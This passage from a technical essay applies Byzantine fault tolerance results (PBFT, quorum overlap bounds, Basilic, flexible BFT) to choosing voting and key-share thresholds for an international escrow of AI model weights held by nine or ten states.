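Signed orders remove the ambiguity. A lieutenant who claims that the commander ordered a retreat must show the commander's signature, which he cannot forge. If the commander signed conflicting orders, the lieutenants exchange them, discover that he is a traitor and follow the agreed default. With signatures, the 1982 algorithm tolerates any number of traitors, provided that messages between loyal generals always arrive and everyone can tell when a message is missing.

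In World 3, however, the states in B sign contradictory statements with their own keys, so they do not need to forge messages from A or C. Group A holds one set of signed statements and group C holds the other, which together prove that B cheated. But messages between A and C are delayed, so they can compare the evidence only after both have acted. If A has already released the weights by then, the proof may help to punish B but cannot reverse the release.

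Dwork and colleagues tabulate the fewest participants needed to tolerate a given number of faults. When the maximum delay is known, signatures remove the requirement for 3f+1 participants. Under partial synchrony, 3f+1 are needed with or without signatures, so "authentication does not improve resiliency". Roughgarden warns against treating the two results as one because they share a threshold. With a known maximum delay and no signatures, the requirement arises because parties can lie about other people's messages, whereas under partial synchrony it arises because a dishonest party can't be distinguished from a slow one.

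Better cryptography will therefore not raise the number of dishonest states that an escrow can tolerate in a vote. If a treaty already requires every government to sign its orders with a secure key, further use of signatures will not raise this limit.

### How a practical protocol uses two rounds of voting

The 3f+1 limit can be reached in practice. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a protocol, usually called PBFT, that keeps several copies of a computer service consistent when some of them are faulty. Earlier protocols either assumed known message delays or were too slow to be practical. Castro and Liskov built a file service on PBFT and found it only 3% slower than a standard one with no copies.

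PBFT uses 3f+1 members and quorums of 2f+1. One member acts as leader and proposes what to do next, and the others replace it if it stops responding. With ten states and f = 3, a quorum has seven members, and a decision to release the weights would proceed as follows.

The leader sends every state a numbered proposal, such as "release" for decision 12. In a round called "prepare", each state that accepts the proposal sends a signed vote to all the others. Under one leader, an honest state votes for only one version of decision 12. A state that has seven matching votes holds a certificate for that version. The leader's proposal counts as one of the seven, according to the University of Washington's course notes, so a state needs the proposal and 2f matching votes from other members, here six.

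Under that leader, nobody can also obtain a certificate for "decision 12: suspend", because the two sets of seven voters would share at least four states, at least one of them honest. PBFT still requires a second round, called "commit", before a state releases the weights. In this round, each state that holds a certificate announces this to the others. A state acts only when it has seven such announcements.

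The states need the second round because the leader may be replaced after the vote but before everyone learns the result. Suppose they skip it, and the leader and two accomplices are dishonest. The leader proposes release to four honest states and suspension to the other three. The four vote for release. The leader and its accomplices do too, but send their votes to only one of the four. That state now has seven votes and releases the weights.

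The others then lose contact with the state that acted and with one other honest state that voted for release. The old leader also stops responding, so they choose a new leader, who asks what happened. Of the seven states that reply, two honest states report voting for release and three honest states report voting for suspension. The two accomplices falsely claim to have voted for suspension. The new leader therefore sees two votes for release and five for suspension.

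The new leader would see the same replies if suspension had won. In that case, all five states that reported voting for suspension would be telling the truth, and the two unreachable states would have added the sixth and seventh votes. The dishonest states would be the old leader and the two that reported voting for release. However the new leader interprets the replies, it will contradict an earlier decision in one of the two cases. It cannot wait for the missing states either, because they may be dishonest and never reply.

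With the commit round, a state acts only after seven states have announced that they hold certificates. The state that received seven votes would therefore not yet have acted, because no other state held a certificate to announce. A new leader must also collect reports from seven states (University at Buffalo slides, 2014). The two groups share at least four states, so at least one honest state belongs to both and will pass its certificate to the new leader.

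The new leader must then propose the same decision again and include the reports, so that the other states can check that it has not ignored a certificate. If there are certificates from several past leaders, the most recent one prevails. A state that has sent its report stops voting under the old leader, since otherwise a certificate could appear after the new leader had counted the reports. *Subtle Details in PBFT* distinguishes certificates from proposals that never gathered enough votes, either because the network failed or because the leader sent conflicting versions. A new leader can safely drop such a proposal, since nobody can have acted on it.

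A dishonest leader can therefore delay a decision but can't produce two contradictory ones. If communications are poor, the states may replace one leader after another without deciding anything. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize for their 1988 paper, which, according to the prize citation, helped to show that safety can hold at all times while progress comes in stable periods. For an escrow, a cut cable might postpone an authorised release, but it would not leave half the governments believing that a release had been agreed and the other half a suspension.

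Voting on a leader's proposal doesn't ensure validity, because a dishonest leader might propose something that no honest state wants. *From Few to Many Faults* therefore has the leader collect signed preferences first. With ten states, at most three of them dishonest, the leader waits for seven preferences. If there are only two options, at least four of the seven must favour the same one, and at least one of those four comes from an honest state. The leader combines the four signatures into a Shoup-style threshold signature and attaches it to the proposal as proof. If all the honest states want release, the dishonest states cannot produce the four signatures needed to propose suspension.

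### Nine states and the meaning of "two thirds"

Nine states can tolerate at most two dishonest members, because 3f+1 ≤ 9 gives f = 2. Tolerating three requires a tenth state. People often summarise the bound as "up to one third may be dishonest", which wrongly implies that nine states can tolerate three. Lamport and colleagues state that more than two thirds must be loyal. Six out of nine is exactly two thirds, so at least seven must be honest.

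The same difference of one appears in the number of votes. With nine members, Forethought's two-thirds rule requires six votes, while a rule requiring more than two thirds would require seven. The results differ only when the number of members is divisible by three.

| States | Most dishonest states tolerable | Votes for "at least two thirds" | Their minimum overlap | Votes for "more than two thirds" | Their minimum overlap |
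|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Any two quorums of six among nine states share at least three states. If only two states equivocate, at least one of the shared states is honest and signs only one of two contradictory orders. The two orders therefore cannot both get the six signatures they need to be valid.

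If three states equivocate, both orders can pass. Three honest states sign "release", three other honest states sign "suspend", and the three dishonest states sign both. Each order then has six valid signatures, and a custodian who sees only one order has no reason to doubt it. The honest states have done nothing wrong, and checking the signatures more carefully would not help.

Requiring seven votes would prevent this. Any two groups of seven would share at least five states, so even four equivocating states could not make both orders valid. However, three silent states could then block every decision, whereas a six-vote rule works with three missing. Nine states therefore cannot protect themselves against three members that may either equivocate or stay silent. With a tenth state, a seven-vote rule would protect against both, and it would no longer matter whether the treaty said "two thirds"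 or "more than two thirds", since either would require seven votes.

If the states expect only two dishonest members, both rules are safe, although Shoup's formula gives seven. With six, a decision can still go through if one state is absent in addition to the two dishonest ones.

The weighted votes in Forethought's plan add some protection. They give the United States a veto over major decisions, so every valid order must carry the US signature. Contradictory orders could both be valid only if the United States and at least two other members signed both. If the United States did not sign contradictory orders, the other members could not make both valid, however many of them were dishonest.

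This protection depends on the honesty of the state whose defection the plan's author fears most. It also requires whoever carries out an order to add up the signers' weighted votes, not just check that six members have signed.

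## Deciding which escrow decisions need overlapping quorums

An escrow decision needs overlapping quorums only if a second decision could contradict it, because overlap prevents two contradictory decisions from both being valid. For these decisions, the states need n ≥ 3f+1. Other decisions need only a threshold that colluders cannot reach and absent states cannot block, so n ≥ 2f+1 is enough.

Opening the stored weights twice creates no conflict, because every opening produces the same file. But "release the weights to country X" and "suspend the release to X" cannot both take effect. Two different lists of the current holders cannot both take effect either, and approving both could leave rival groups each claiming to run the escrow.

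Forethought applies one voting rule to all its major decisions, including choosing a developer and judging whether a non-member is in good standing. The table applies the test to some of these decisions and to others that an escrow would add.

| Decision | What would contradict it | Needs overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the stored weights | Nothing, unless the states can also issue a binding order to keep them locked | Usually not |
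| Release the weights to X | Suspending the release to X | Yes |
| Choose a company to develop the model | Choosing another company | Only if the contract is exclusive |
| Declare a non-member in good standing | Declaring that it is not | Yes |
| Recognise a list of current holders | Recognising a different list | Yes |
| Assign the one permitted use of a model | Assigning it to another project | Yes |

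### Why withdrawing access is harder than granting it

Database researchers have a similar test, the CALM theorem. *Keeping CALM* (2019) explains that machines can reach consistent results without coordinating if and only if new information can never overturn their earlier conclusions. "Six states have supplied shares" stays true whatever arrives later, whereas "X is still entitled to access" may already be false because of a suspension that a machine has not yet received.

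Some agreement protocols use the same distinction to save work. The one in *Generalized Paxos Made Byzantine (and Less Complex)* (2017) requires participants to process commands in the same order only when the order affects the result.

Frey, Gestin and Raynal proved a more specific result about permissions in *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects* (2023). They compared an allow list, which records what managers have authorised, with a deny list, which records what they have revoked. A late permission makes a user wait, which is harmless, but a late revocation may let in someone who should have been kept out. They therefore require that once a check has failed because of a revocation, every later check fails too. Because of this requirement, the verifiers, the participants that carry out the checks, need to reach agreement for a deny list but not for an allow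 list.

The proof uses a deny list to reach agreement. Each verifier writes down a proposal, checks that a test credential is valid, revokes the credential, and then repeats the check until it fails. From then on no check can succeed, so the record of who passed is final and the same for every verifier. They can then apply a fixed rule to that record, such as adopting the proposal of the first verifier on it alphabetically. Anyone who can build such a deny list can therefore solve the agreement problem.

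The difficulty depends on the number of verifiers, not the number of managers. In an escrow, the verifiers are those who act on the orders, such as the data centres that give X access. If only one data centre served X, it could process orders as they arrived, and no other centre could act differently, but the states would depend on that centre being honest. Frey and colleagues assume that verifiers may crash but never lie, and that they communicate through shared memory. Their result therefore supports the contradiction test only by analogy, and it doesn't give a quorum size for nine governments.

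### How one state can make two orders valid

Suppose an order needs five signatures from nine states. States 1 to 5 sign "release to X", and states 5 to 9 sign "suspend X". State 5 signed both, so both orders are valid. X can take the release order to one data centre while another centre receives the suspension.

A simple majority works when all the states vote in the same room, because the others would see state 5 vote twice. If governments instead exchange signed documents over separate channels, a single state that votes twice can break majority rule.

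Under a six-signature rule, at least three states would have to sign both orders, according to the overlap formula 2q − n. The table compares this rule with others.

| Signatures required (q) | States that must sign both orders | Absent states survived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring one more signature means it takes two more equivocators to break the vote, but the vote can tolerate one fewer absence. A treaty should not simply copy the key threshold into its voting rule, because a key that needs five of nine shares resists four colluders, while a vote that needs five of nine signatures fails with one equivocator.

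A state may still change its mind. Signing a release in March and a suspension in June is not equivocation if the orders carry different numbers and the later one replaces the earlier. An honest state only has to avoid signing two different orders with the same number.

### Limiting the number of uses

Numbering also matters if the states want to limit how often a model is used. Suppose they allow three research projects to run it on hardware they control, and each project needs six approvals. Limiting each state to three approvals can fail to keep the total to three projects, even if every state is honest.

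Suppose four projects apply. States 1 to 3 reject the first, states 4 and 5 the second, states 6 and 7 the third, and states 8 and 9 the fourth. Each state has approved exactly three projects, but the first project has six approvals and the others have seven each, so all four can go ahead.

The states can prevent this by issuing three numbered permits and approving only one project for each number. Two orders that assign permit 2 to different projects then contradict each other, and three states would have to sign both orders to make both valid.

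Designers of digital money face the same problem when someone tries to spend a coin twice. Bezerra and Kuznetsov (2022), in *How to Tame Multiple Spending in Decentralized Cryptocurrencies*, study systems in which each user chooses whom to trust, and relate those choices to the number of times an asset can be spent. The calculation is simpler for an escrow with one quorum size. If f states equivocate, each rival project still needs at least q − f honest signatures, and each of the n − f honest states signs for only one. The number of projects that can share a permit is therefore at most

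(n − f) / (q − f), rounded down.

With three equivocators among nine states, a five-signature rule could let three projects use the same permit, and a six-signature rule could let two.

### Voting before releasing shares, or voting by releasing them

The CALM theorem shows that some decisions need coordination, but *Complete CALM* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't show where in the process that coordination belongs. In an escrow, the states could vote first and hand over their shares only when they see a valid release order, or handing over a share could itself count as a vote for release.

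*The Latency Price of Threshold Cryptosystem in Blockchains* (Xiang, Das and colleagues, 2024) compares similar designs. The members of some blockchains hold shares of a secret, which they use to generate a random number for each new block of transactions. They usually agree on the block before sending the shares needed for its random number. In a faster design, they send those shares with their final votes, which saves a round of messages. A version of this design cut the wait for random numbers on the Aptos blockchain from 85.5 to 24.7 milliseconds.

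If the states vote before opening the file, the vote needs n ≥ 3f+1, so nine states can tolerate two dishonest members. Opening the file needs only n ≥ 2f+1, but honest holders hand over their shares when they see a valid order, so the whole design can tolerate only as many dishonest states as the vote can. With a 5-of-9 key and a six-signature vote, four colluding states could not open the file by themselves, but three could still produce contradictory orders by signing both.

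Raising the key threshold does not solve this. Suppose orders need five signatures and the key needs six shares. State 5 signs both orders, as before, and the release order reaches state 6 first. State 6 voted for suspension, but it sees a valid order, accepts that it was outvoted and hands over its share. Its share and the five signers' shares open the weights, while states 7 to 9 believe the release has been suspended.

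When states vote with their shares, an honest state either hands over its share or signs the suspension, but never both. In the same example, states 6 to 9 would keep their shares and the weights would stay locked. The key threshold also acts as a voting threshold, so it has to meet the stricter requirement.

To see why, suppose an opening needs m shares and a suspension needs q signatures. The two groups have at least m + q − n states in common, and this number must be greater than f:

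m + q ≥ n + f + 1

As in an ordinary vote, neither m nor q can exceed n − f. Setting both to n − f again gives n ≥ 3f+1, so the bound for agreement applies even though there is no separate vote.

The two thresholds can differ, because only an opening and a suspension contradict each other. With nine states, two of them dishonest, the thresholds must add up to at least twelve and neither can exceed seven. The states could require seven shares to open and five signatures to suspend, five shares and seven signatures, or six of each. The first option suits states that mainly fear an irreversible release, and the second suits states that mainly fear being cut off.

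If the states don't need a binding suspension, n ≥ 2f+1 is enough, and the weights stay locked until m shares arrive. But nobody can treat a refusal as final, because another state may still hand over the missing share.

Voting with shares is also dangerous if the key threshold is lower than the number of votes needed. Xiang and colleagues point out that a blockchain's secret output could then become known before the decision was final. In an escrow, if a release needed seven votes but the key needed only five shares, five votes would be enough to open the file even though the ballot had failed.

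Failed votes are dangerous even when the thresholds match. On a blockchain, the shares sent for one block are useless for the next, but an escrow's key stays the same. Under a 6-of-9 rule, three states might hand over their shares in a failed vote in January, and three others might do so in June. Anyone who kept the January shares would then have six, even though each proposal won only three votes. The remedy, as after a failed opening, is to issue new shares.

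For most governments, voting before revealing any key shares is safer, because a failed vote then exposes none of them. Voting first adds a round of messages, but the delay matters little when each decision may take days.

### Why the orders should be signed

An agreed suspension works only if those who must carry it out learn of it. Suppose order 12 releases the weights to X and order 13 suspends the release. X can show order 12 to a data centre and withhold order 13. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) describes this as the general problem with revoking signed permissions, since the person asking for access chooses which documents to present.

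The data centre should therefore ask the holders for the latest order. Some may not reply and others may lie, so it relies on the overlap between the states that recorded the suspension and those that answer. Malkhi and Reiter's requirements for signed and unsigned data apply here. With b dishonest holders, they are:

| Kind of quorum | Records | Overlap needed | Holders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
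| Dissemination | Signed | b + 1 | n ≥ 3b+1 |
| Masking | Unsigned | 2b + 1 | n ≥ 4b+1 |

If orders are signed and two of the nine holders are dishonest, a quorum of six is enough. Suppose states 1 to 6 record the suspension and the data centre later asks states 4 to 9. States 5 and 6 are dishonest and hide it, but state 4 produces order 13 with its signatures. One copy is enough, because the signatures prove it is genuine.

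If the orders are unsigned, the data centre can't tell whether state 4 is reporting a real suspension or inventing one. It should believe only what at least three states report, since two dishonest states cannot make three false reports. This requires quorums of seven. For example, if states 1 to 7 record the suspension and the centre asks states 3 to 9, then states 3, 4 and 5 still report order 13 even if states 6 and 7 lie. The centre then follows the highest-numbered order that at least three states have reported.

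A reader who followed the most common answer would miss the suspension. States 8 and 9 have not yet heard of it and honestly report order 12 as the latest. States 6 and 7 falsely report the same, so four states support order 12 and three support order 13. Malkhi and Reiter show that relying on the most common answer requires n ≥ 5b, so nine holders could tolerate only one dishonest state.

Nine holders can therefore tolerate two dishonest states with or without signatures. Signatures reduce the quorum from seven to six, however, so the data centre can still get a reliable answer if one more holder is absent. With ten holders, signatures raise the number of dishonest states tolerated from two to three. Signing an order takes a government almost no effort, so there is little reason to use unsigned ones. The signature must also cover the order's number, because otherwise a dishonest holder could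 renumber an old release and present it as the latest order.

Systems that use signed records can sometimes tolerate even more dishonest holders. *Small Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin) shows that n ≥ 2b+1 holders can tolerate b dishonest ones if every message eventually arrives and the sender does not wait for confirmation. Nine states could send each order to all nine holders and later ask any five, which would work even if four holders were dishonest, but the sender would not know when a suspension order had reached everyone. The method also only helps with finding an order that the states have already agreed on. Choosing between rival orders still requires n ≥ 3f+1.

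*Write Markers for Probabilistic Quorum Systems*, by Merideth and Reiter, describes a system that can tolerate faults in almost half its servers, even without signed records, by accepting a small chance of error. The guarantee requires a large enough number of servers and a random choice of which ones to contact, so it offers little to an escrow with nine holders.

### What a suspension can achieve after an opening

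One objection is that nobody can recall the weights once X has copied them. A later agreement between the states on a suspension may then seem worthless, and so may the extra signatures needed for overlapping quorums.

The objection is correct about a readable copy on X's own machines, where the states cannot limit the number of uses either. But before the opening, overlap ensures that if the states have agreed on a suspension, X cannot also obtain a valid release order with the same number. This protection is more important because an opening is irreversible.

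Under a simpler rule, a suspension would always override a release when both appear. *On Extend-Only Directed Posets and Derived Byzantine-Tolerant Replicated Data Types (Extended Version)* (2023) uses a similar rule, applying revocations before other actions that happen at the same time. Quorums would not need to overlap, because everyone who saw both orders would settle the conflict in the same way. This could work if X uses the model through a data centre that can cut off access, since X would keep access only until the suspension arrived. It would not work for a release of the weights, because X could copy them before then.

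Several decisions still matter after X has a copy. The states can withhold updates and later models if these are encrypted under different keys. They can also change the list of holders for future escrows. Under Forethought's plan, countries in good standing receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its equity and the right to trade in AI products. The members could withdraw all of these, so a vote on X's standing would still need overlapping quorums. Without them, one group of states could validly restore X's trading rights while another validly removed them.

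## Counting dishonest and absent states separately

A vote among nine states tolerates two faulty members (f = 2) whether it requires six signatures or seven. But only the six-signature rule still works when three states are silent, and only the seven-signature rule still prevents contradictory orders when three states equivocate. This difference doesn't show up in f because f is the smaller of two limits, one on equivocating states and one on missing states.

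Using a single f for both kinds of failure can also overstate how many members an escrow needs. Suppose the founders trust one another's honesty but expect that up to four of them may be out of reach in a crisis. Nine members are enough, because any two groups of five share at least one state and no state signs contradictory orders. The formula n ≥ 3f+1 would require thirteen. If the founders instead expect that four members may sign contradictory orders but will always answer, nine members are still enough if orders require seven signatures.

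### Deriving the two bounds

When the states open the weights, the b dishonest and d double-dealing states may pool their shares, so m must be larger than b + d. The dishonest states may instead withhold their shares, and the a absent states supply none, so m cannot exceed n − b − a:

b + d + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − b − a

A suitable m exists only if

n ≥ 2b + d + a + 1.

This assumes that the operator can recognise false shares, for example with Feldman's commitments, so that each one counts only as a missing share.

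When the states vote, any two quorums must overlap in more than b + d states, so 2q − n ≥ b + d + 1. The vote must also succeed without the dishonest and absent states, so q ≤ n − b − a. Substituting the largest permitted q gives 2(n − b − a) − n ≥ b + d + 1, and therefore

n ≥ 3b + d + 2a + 1.

The bounds put a price on each kind of faulty state, in extra holders.

| Kind of state | Extra holders needed for opening | Extra holders needed for deciding |
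|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 2 | 3 |
| Double-dealing | 1 | 1 |
| Absent | 1 | 2 |

Each absent state that the vote must tolerate raises the number of holders required by two, because it lowers the largest usable quorum by one, and two quorums that are each one state smaller may share two fewer states. A state that only double-deals raises the number by one, because it doesn't change the quorum size but requires one more state in the overlap. A dishonest state can both double-deal and be absent, so it raises the number by three. If every faulty state is dishonest, the bounds become the familiar 2f+1 and 3f+1.

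### Why no voting protocol can do better

*Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) proves that the voting bound holds for every protocol under partial synchrony. It calls the three kinds of fault Byzantine, deceitful and benign. The proof extends Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's argument, in which group B tells groups A and C different things while messages between A and C are delayed.

The attack works only if the protocol can decide without A and can also decide without C, so A and C can each contain up to b + a states. Group B can contain up to b + d states, the most that may equivocate. The attack succeeds whenever all n states fit into the three groups, which happens when n ≤ 2(b + a) + (b + d) = 3b + d + 2a.

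Nine states are too few to withstand two dishonest members and two absent ones. Suppose the states are divided into group A with four, group B with one and group C with four. Any four states may be silent, since dishonest states can also withhold replies, so A and B must be able to decide without C, and B and C without A. If the single state in B is dishonest, it can lead A to release the weights and C to suspend the release.

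Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also give a family of protocols, called Basilic, that reaches the bound. The hard part is stopping double-dealing states from blocking a vote by sending different answers to different states. Suppose states 1 to 4 are honest, states 5 and 6 are double-dealing and states 7 to 9 are absent. If an order requires six signatures, all six states that respond must sign it. States 5 and 6 could send "release" to states 1 and 2 and "suspend" to states 3 and 4, and no order would ever get six signatures.

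In Basilic, a state that has waited too long sends the others all the signed messages it has received. States 1 to 4 would then see that states 5 and 6 had signed both orders. They would exclude both and require one fewer signature for each exclusion. Seven states would remain, and an order would need four signatures, which the honest states can supply. The lower number is still safe because any two groups of four among seven share at least one state, and no equivocators are left.

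Governments would have to agree in advance, by treaty, that a member loses its vote at once, without a hearing, if it signs two contradictory statements. If they refuse, a double-dealing state can obstruct votes indefinitely, and the designer should count it as dishonest in the voting bound. According to Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, earlier protocols that could identify double-dealing members but did not exclude them could fail with only one such member and slightly under a third of the members absent. Excluding a state from the vote doesn't cancel its key share, so the key threshold stays the same until the states issue new shares.

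The bound for opening the weights has the same form as Basilic's condition for eventual consensus, an easier problem in which members may disagree for a while but must end up with the same decision. Basilic solves it if n > 2b + d + a. Every decision needs at least one honest supporter, just as every opening needs at least one honest share, but quorums don't have to overlap. Honest members who discover conflicting decisions exchange them and apply a fixed rule, such as keeping the smaller of two values.

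Opening the escrow needs no such repair, because every opening produces the same file. A vote on release has to meet the stricter bound, because a repair would come too late if X had already copied the weights.

### An earlier version for data centres

*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) had already separated silence from misbehaviour. UpRight is a software library that keeps data-centre services running when some machines fail. Its operator chooses u, the total number of failures the service should survive, and r, how many of those may involve sending wrong information. With u = 3 and r = 1, the service keeps running if three machines crash, or if two crash and one sends false answers.

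They counted silent machines separately from those that send false messages, partly because silence is more common. Separate counts also let operators keep the crash protection they already wanted and add a little protection against false messages with modest overhead.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli give the number of machines UpRight needs as n = 2u + r + 1, but they describe u as the number of machines that send wrong messages and r as the number that are silent. Under Clement and colleagues' definitions, u is b + a and r is b, so the formula becomes n = 3b + 2a + 1, the voting bound without double-dealing states. Nine states could therefore have u = 3 and r = 2.

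Two features of UpRight apply well to governments. UpRight counts a machine that crashes and later recovers as failed only while it is down. Likewise, a state whose government refuses to cooperate is absent only until that government agrees. UpRight also stays safe however many machines are silent, because silence can delay a decision but cannot create a contradictory one.

UpRight has no category for states that cheat but always take part. It would count two equivocating states and three absent ones as five failures, too many for u = 3, although nine states can tolerate that combination if they exclude proven equivocators.

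### What nine states can tolerate

With nine states, the conditions for a vote are b + d ≤ 2q − 10 and b + a ≤ 9 − q. The table lists the largest combinations that meet both.

| Signatures required (q) | Dishonest | Double-dealing | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Every row meets the bound exactly, so one more faulty state of any kind would break either safety or liveness. The six-signature rule, which matches Forethought's two thirds, can tolerate two dishonest states and one absent state, or one dishonest, one double-dealing and two absent states, or two double-dealing and three absent states. The five-signature rule suits only founders who are sure of one another's honesty.

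A 6-of-9 key is sturdier than a six-signature vote. For the same numbers of dishonest and absent states, it withstands three more double-dealing ones.

### What one more signature buys

Tolerating one fewer absent state lets a vote withstand two more equivocating states, but lets the key withstand only one more colluding state.

The two limits also matter separately when there are too many dishonest states to preserve both safety and liveness. With three dishonest states among nine, the founders can still preserve liveness by requiring six signatures or safety by requiring seven.

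Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, a paper for the 2025 Financial Cryptography conference, chart which pairs of limits are possible. Let S be the largest number of dishonest members with which a protocol is still safe, and L the largest number with which it is still live. They report that under partial synchrony every protocol must satisfy

2L + S < n.

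For nine states, 2L + S can be at most eight. Every rule from five signatures to nine reaches that limit, so no protocol can improve on the L or S of one of these rules without lowering the other. Each added signature lowers L by one and raises S by two, from L = 4 and S = 0 at five signatures to L = 0 and S = 8 at nine. Resilience is usually measured by the smaller of L and S, so six signatures (L = 3, S = 2) and seven (L = 2, S = 4) both appear as f = 2.

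The chart covers sixteen sets of assumptions about the network, the voters and those who rely on the result. Under partial synchrony, it makes no difference whether a data centre watches the vote continuously or checks occasionally, or whether data centres can pass on what they have heard. These details do matter in networks with known delays, which allow better pairs.

Sridhar and colleagues report that no protocol can guarantee both safety and liveness against any positive share of dishonest voters if any number of voters may drop out and messages may also be late. This counts against a treaty rule such as "two thirds of the members present". If a cable failure split the nine states into groups of five and four, each group could treat the other as absent and pass its own order, even if every state were honest. The required number has to be a share of all the members, so too many absences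 will stop the vote.

### Letting each party choose how many votes to wait for

Parties that rely on the same vote can apply different rules to it. In *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019) let users of one system wait for different numbers of votes, depending on which faults they expect. Besides ordinary dishonest members, they consider "alive-but-corrupt" ones, which try to get contradictory decisions accepted but help the vote finish if they can't. They reason that a blockchain member can profit by spending money twice, while stopping the system usually earns it nothing and may cost it fees.

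The members hold two rounds of voting with a fixed quorum, say six of nine. Anyone who relies on the result may wait for more than six votes in each round. Suppose a data centre waits for eight votes for release. A rival order needs six votes, and groups of eight and six among nine states share at least five states. Four equivocators are too few to mislead this data centre, while three could mislead one that waits for six votes.

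| Votes a party waits for | Equivocators withstood | Silent states withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 |

Here one more vote protects against only one more equivocator, because the rival order still needs only six votes. Raising the quorum by one vote for everybody protects against two more, because the rival order then needs another vote too.

Malkhi and colleagues suggest that a user might wait for more votes before accepting a payment of $1 million than one of $5, because more members may be willing to collude over the larger sum. A user who notices conflicting votes could also become more cautious afterwards. Similarly, a data centre could accept six signatures for routine maintenance but wait for eight before it hands over a new model.

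With this flexibility, the protocol guarantees agreement only between users whose assumptions are correct. A user who has assumed too few faults may have to reverse a decision later, but a data centre cannot reverse a release. If one centre accepts six signatures when three states are equivocating, it may give X the weights even though the other members' centres were waiting for eight. For releases, the treaty should therefore set a minimum that binds every custodian. Individual choice works better for decisions that each state carries out on its own territory and can undo.

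The assumption about motives also fits states less well than blockchain members. A government that already has a comparable model of its own may gain from locking its partners out, so it might both equivocate and stay silent. Such a state is dishonest rather than double-dealing, and tolerating it in the vote takes three extra holders instead of one. Even for blockchains, the proof that the vote keeps making progress assumes that every user has chosen a safe rule, and Malkhi and colleagues acknowledge that corrupt members who can deceive somebody may stop helping.

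### What a faster decision costs

Extra holders can also buy speed. PBFT needs three successive messages to reach a decision, one for the leader's proposal and one for each of the two rounds of voting. Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino (2026), in *Orcaella*, ask how many members it takes to decide after a single round when up to f of them may be fully dishonest and c others may crash. They prove that it takes

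n ≥ 5f + 3c + 1.

To tolerate one dishonest and one crashed member, this faster path needs nine members, whereas the ordinary voting bound needs only six.

In the earlier example without a commit round, a new leader could not tell from the replies which order had won. The extra members solve this problem. With nine states, f = 1 and c = 1, a fast decision takes seven votes. A new leader also collects seven reports, at least five of them from states that voted for the winning order. At most one of those five lies, so the winning order has at least four reports and any rival has at most three.

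Orcaella also has a slower path, which takes four successive messages and withstands additional alive-but-corrupt members, as long as there are fewer than n − 3f − 2c of them. With nine states, f = 1 and c = 1, that allows three more, or four equivocators in all, the same number that an ordinary seven-signature rule can withstand. If equivocators produce conflicting results on the fast path, the slower path remains safe, but voting stops until a recovery procedure finishes, and that procedure relies on known message delays.

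Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino give several configurations for about 100 members. One allows for 12 dishonest and 13 crashed members. It keeps working with 25 members offline, and its slower path withstands 49 equivocators. Another allows for 5 dishonest and 25 crashed members. It keeps working with 30 members offline, but its slower path withstands only 40 equivocators. Again, tolerating one more absent member means tolerating about two fewer equivocators.

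The faster path may be worth the additional members for a payment network. Governments that take days to vote gain almost nothing from saving one message, so they would do better to use any additional members to tolerate more faults.

### Choosing by relative harm

Founders can begin by writing down the largest numbers of dishonest, double-dealing and absent states that they want to survive. The vote can be both safe and live if some whole number q satisfies

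(n + b + d + 1) / 2 ≤ q ≤ n − b − a.

The lower limit on q is the smallest quorum that prevents contradictory orders, and the upper limit is the largest that prevents a lockout. If several values fit, the states can choose by comparing the harm that unexpected faults would cause under each. If none fits, they can recruit more members or decide whether contradictory orders or a lockout would be worse.

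Take the choice between six and seven signatures. Seven is safer only if three or four states are willing to equivocate, because both rules withstand two and neither withstands five. Seven is worse only if exactly three states are missing, because both rules work with two missing and neither works with four. Seven is therefore the better choice if

harm of contradictory orders × chance of three or four equivocators

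is greater than

harm of a lockout × chance of exactly three missing states.

Suppose three states were twenty times as likely to be missing as three or four were to equivocate. Requiring a seventh signature would then be justified only if contradictory orders were more than twenty times as harmful as a lockout. Raising the key threshold from six shares to seven is much harder to justify in an escrow of nine, because it helps only if exactly six states collude. Nobody has reliable figures for these chances, but founders can at least use the comparison to see which events they disagree about.

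The argument for a high number is that nobody can recall a leaked model, whereas most lockouts end. A leak may also harm countries that had no say. On this view, the founders should accept many delayed releases to avoid one wrongful release.

However, a government gives up its own copy of the weights, or its own rival project, because the others have promised that it can use the model when the rules entitle it to. If three absent partners can lock it out despite that promise, it has a reason to keep a secret copy or start building its own model. A threshold that looks safe could therefore make a leak more likely.

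An order that grants something and an order that withdraws it can have different thresholds, as with openings and suspensions. With mixed faults, the two thresholds must add up to at least n + b + d + 1, and neither can exceed n − b − a. Nine states that expect one dishonest, one double-dealing and one absent member could therefore require seven signatures to release the weights and five to suspend the release. For access through a data centre that they can cut off, they could instead require five signatures to grant access and seven to withdraw it. That would protect a member from being shut out, and a mistaken grant would last only until seven states agreed to end it.

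## Deadlines, cut communications and proof of fault

The voting bounds so far allow for messages that are late by an unknown amount. If every message arrives by a known deadline and every state signs its statements, nine states can reach agreement despite four dishonest members instead of two. But if messages miss the deadline, even honest states can make contradictory decisions.

### Why deadlines and signatures help

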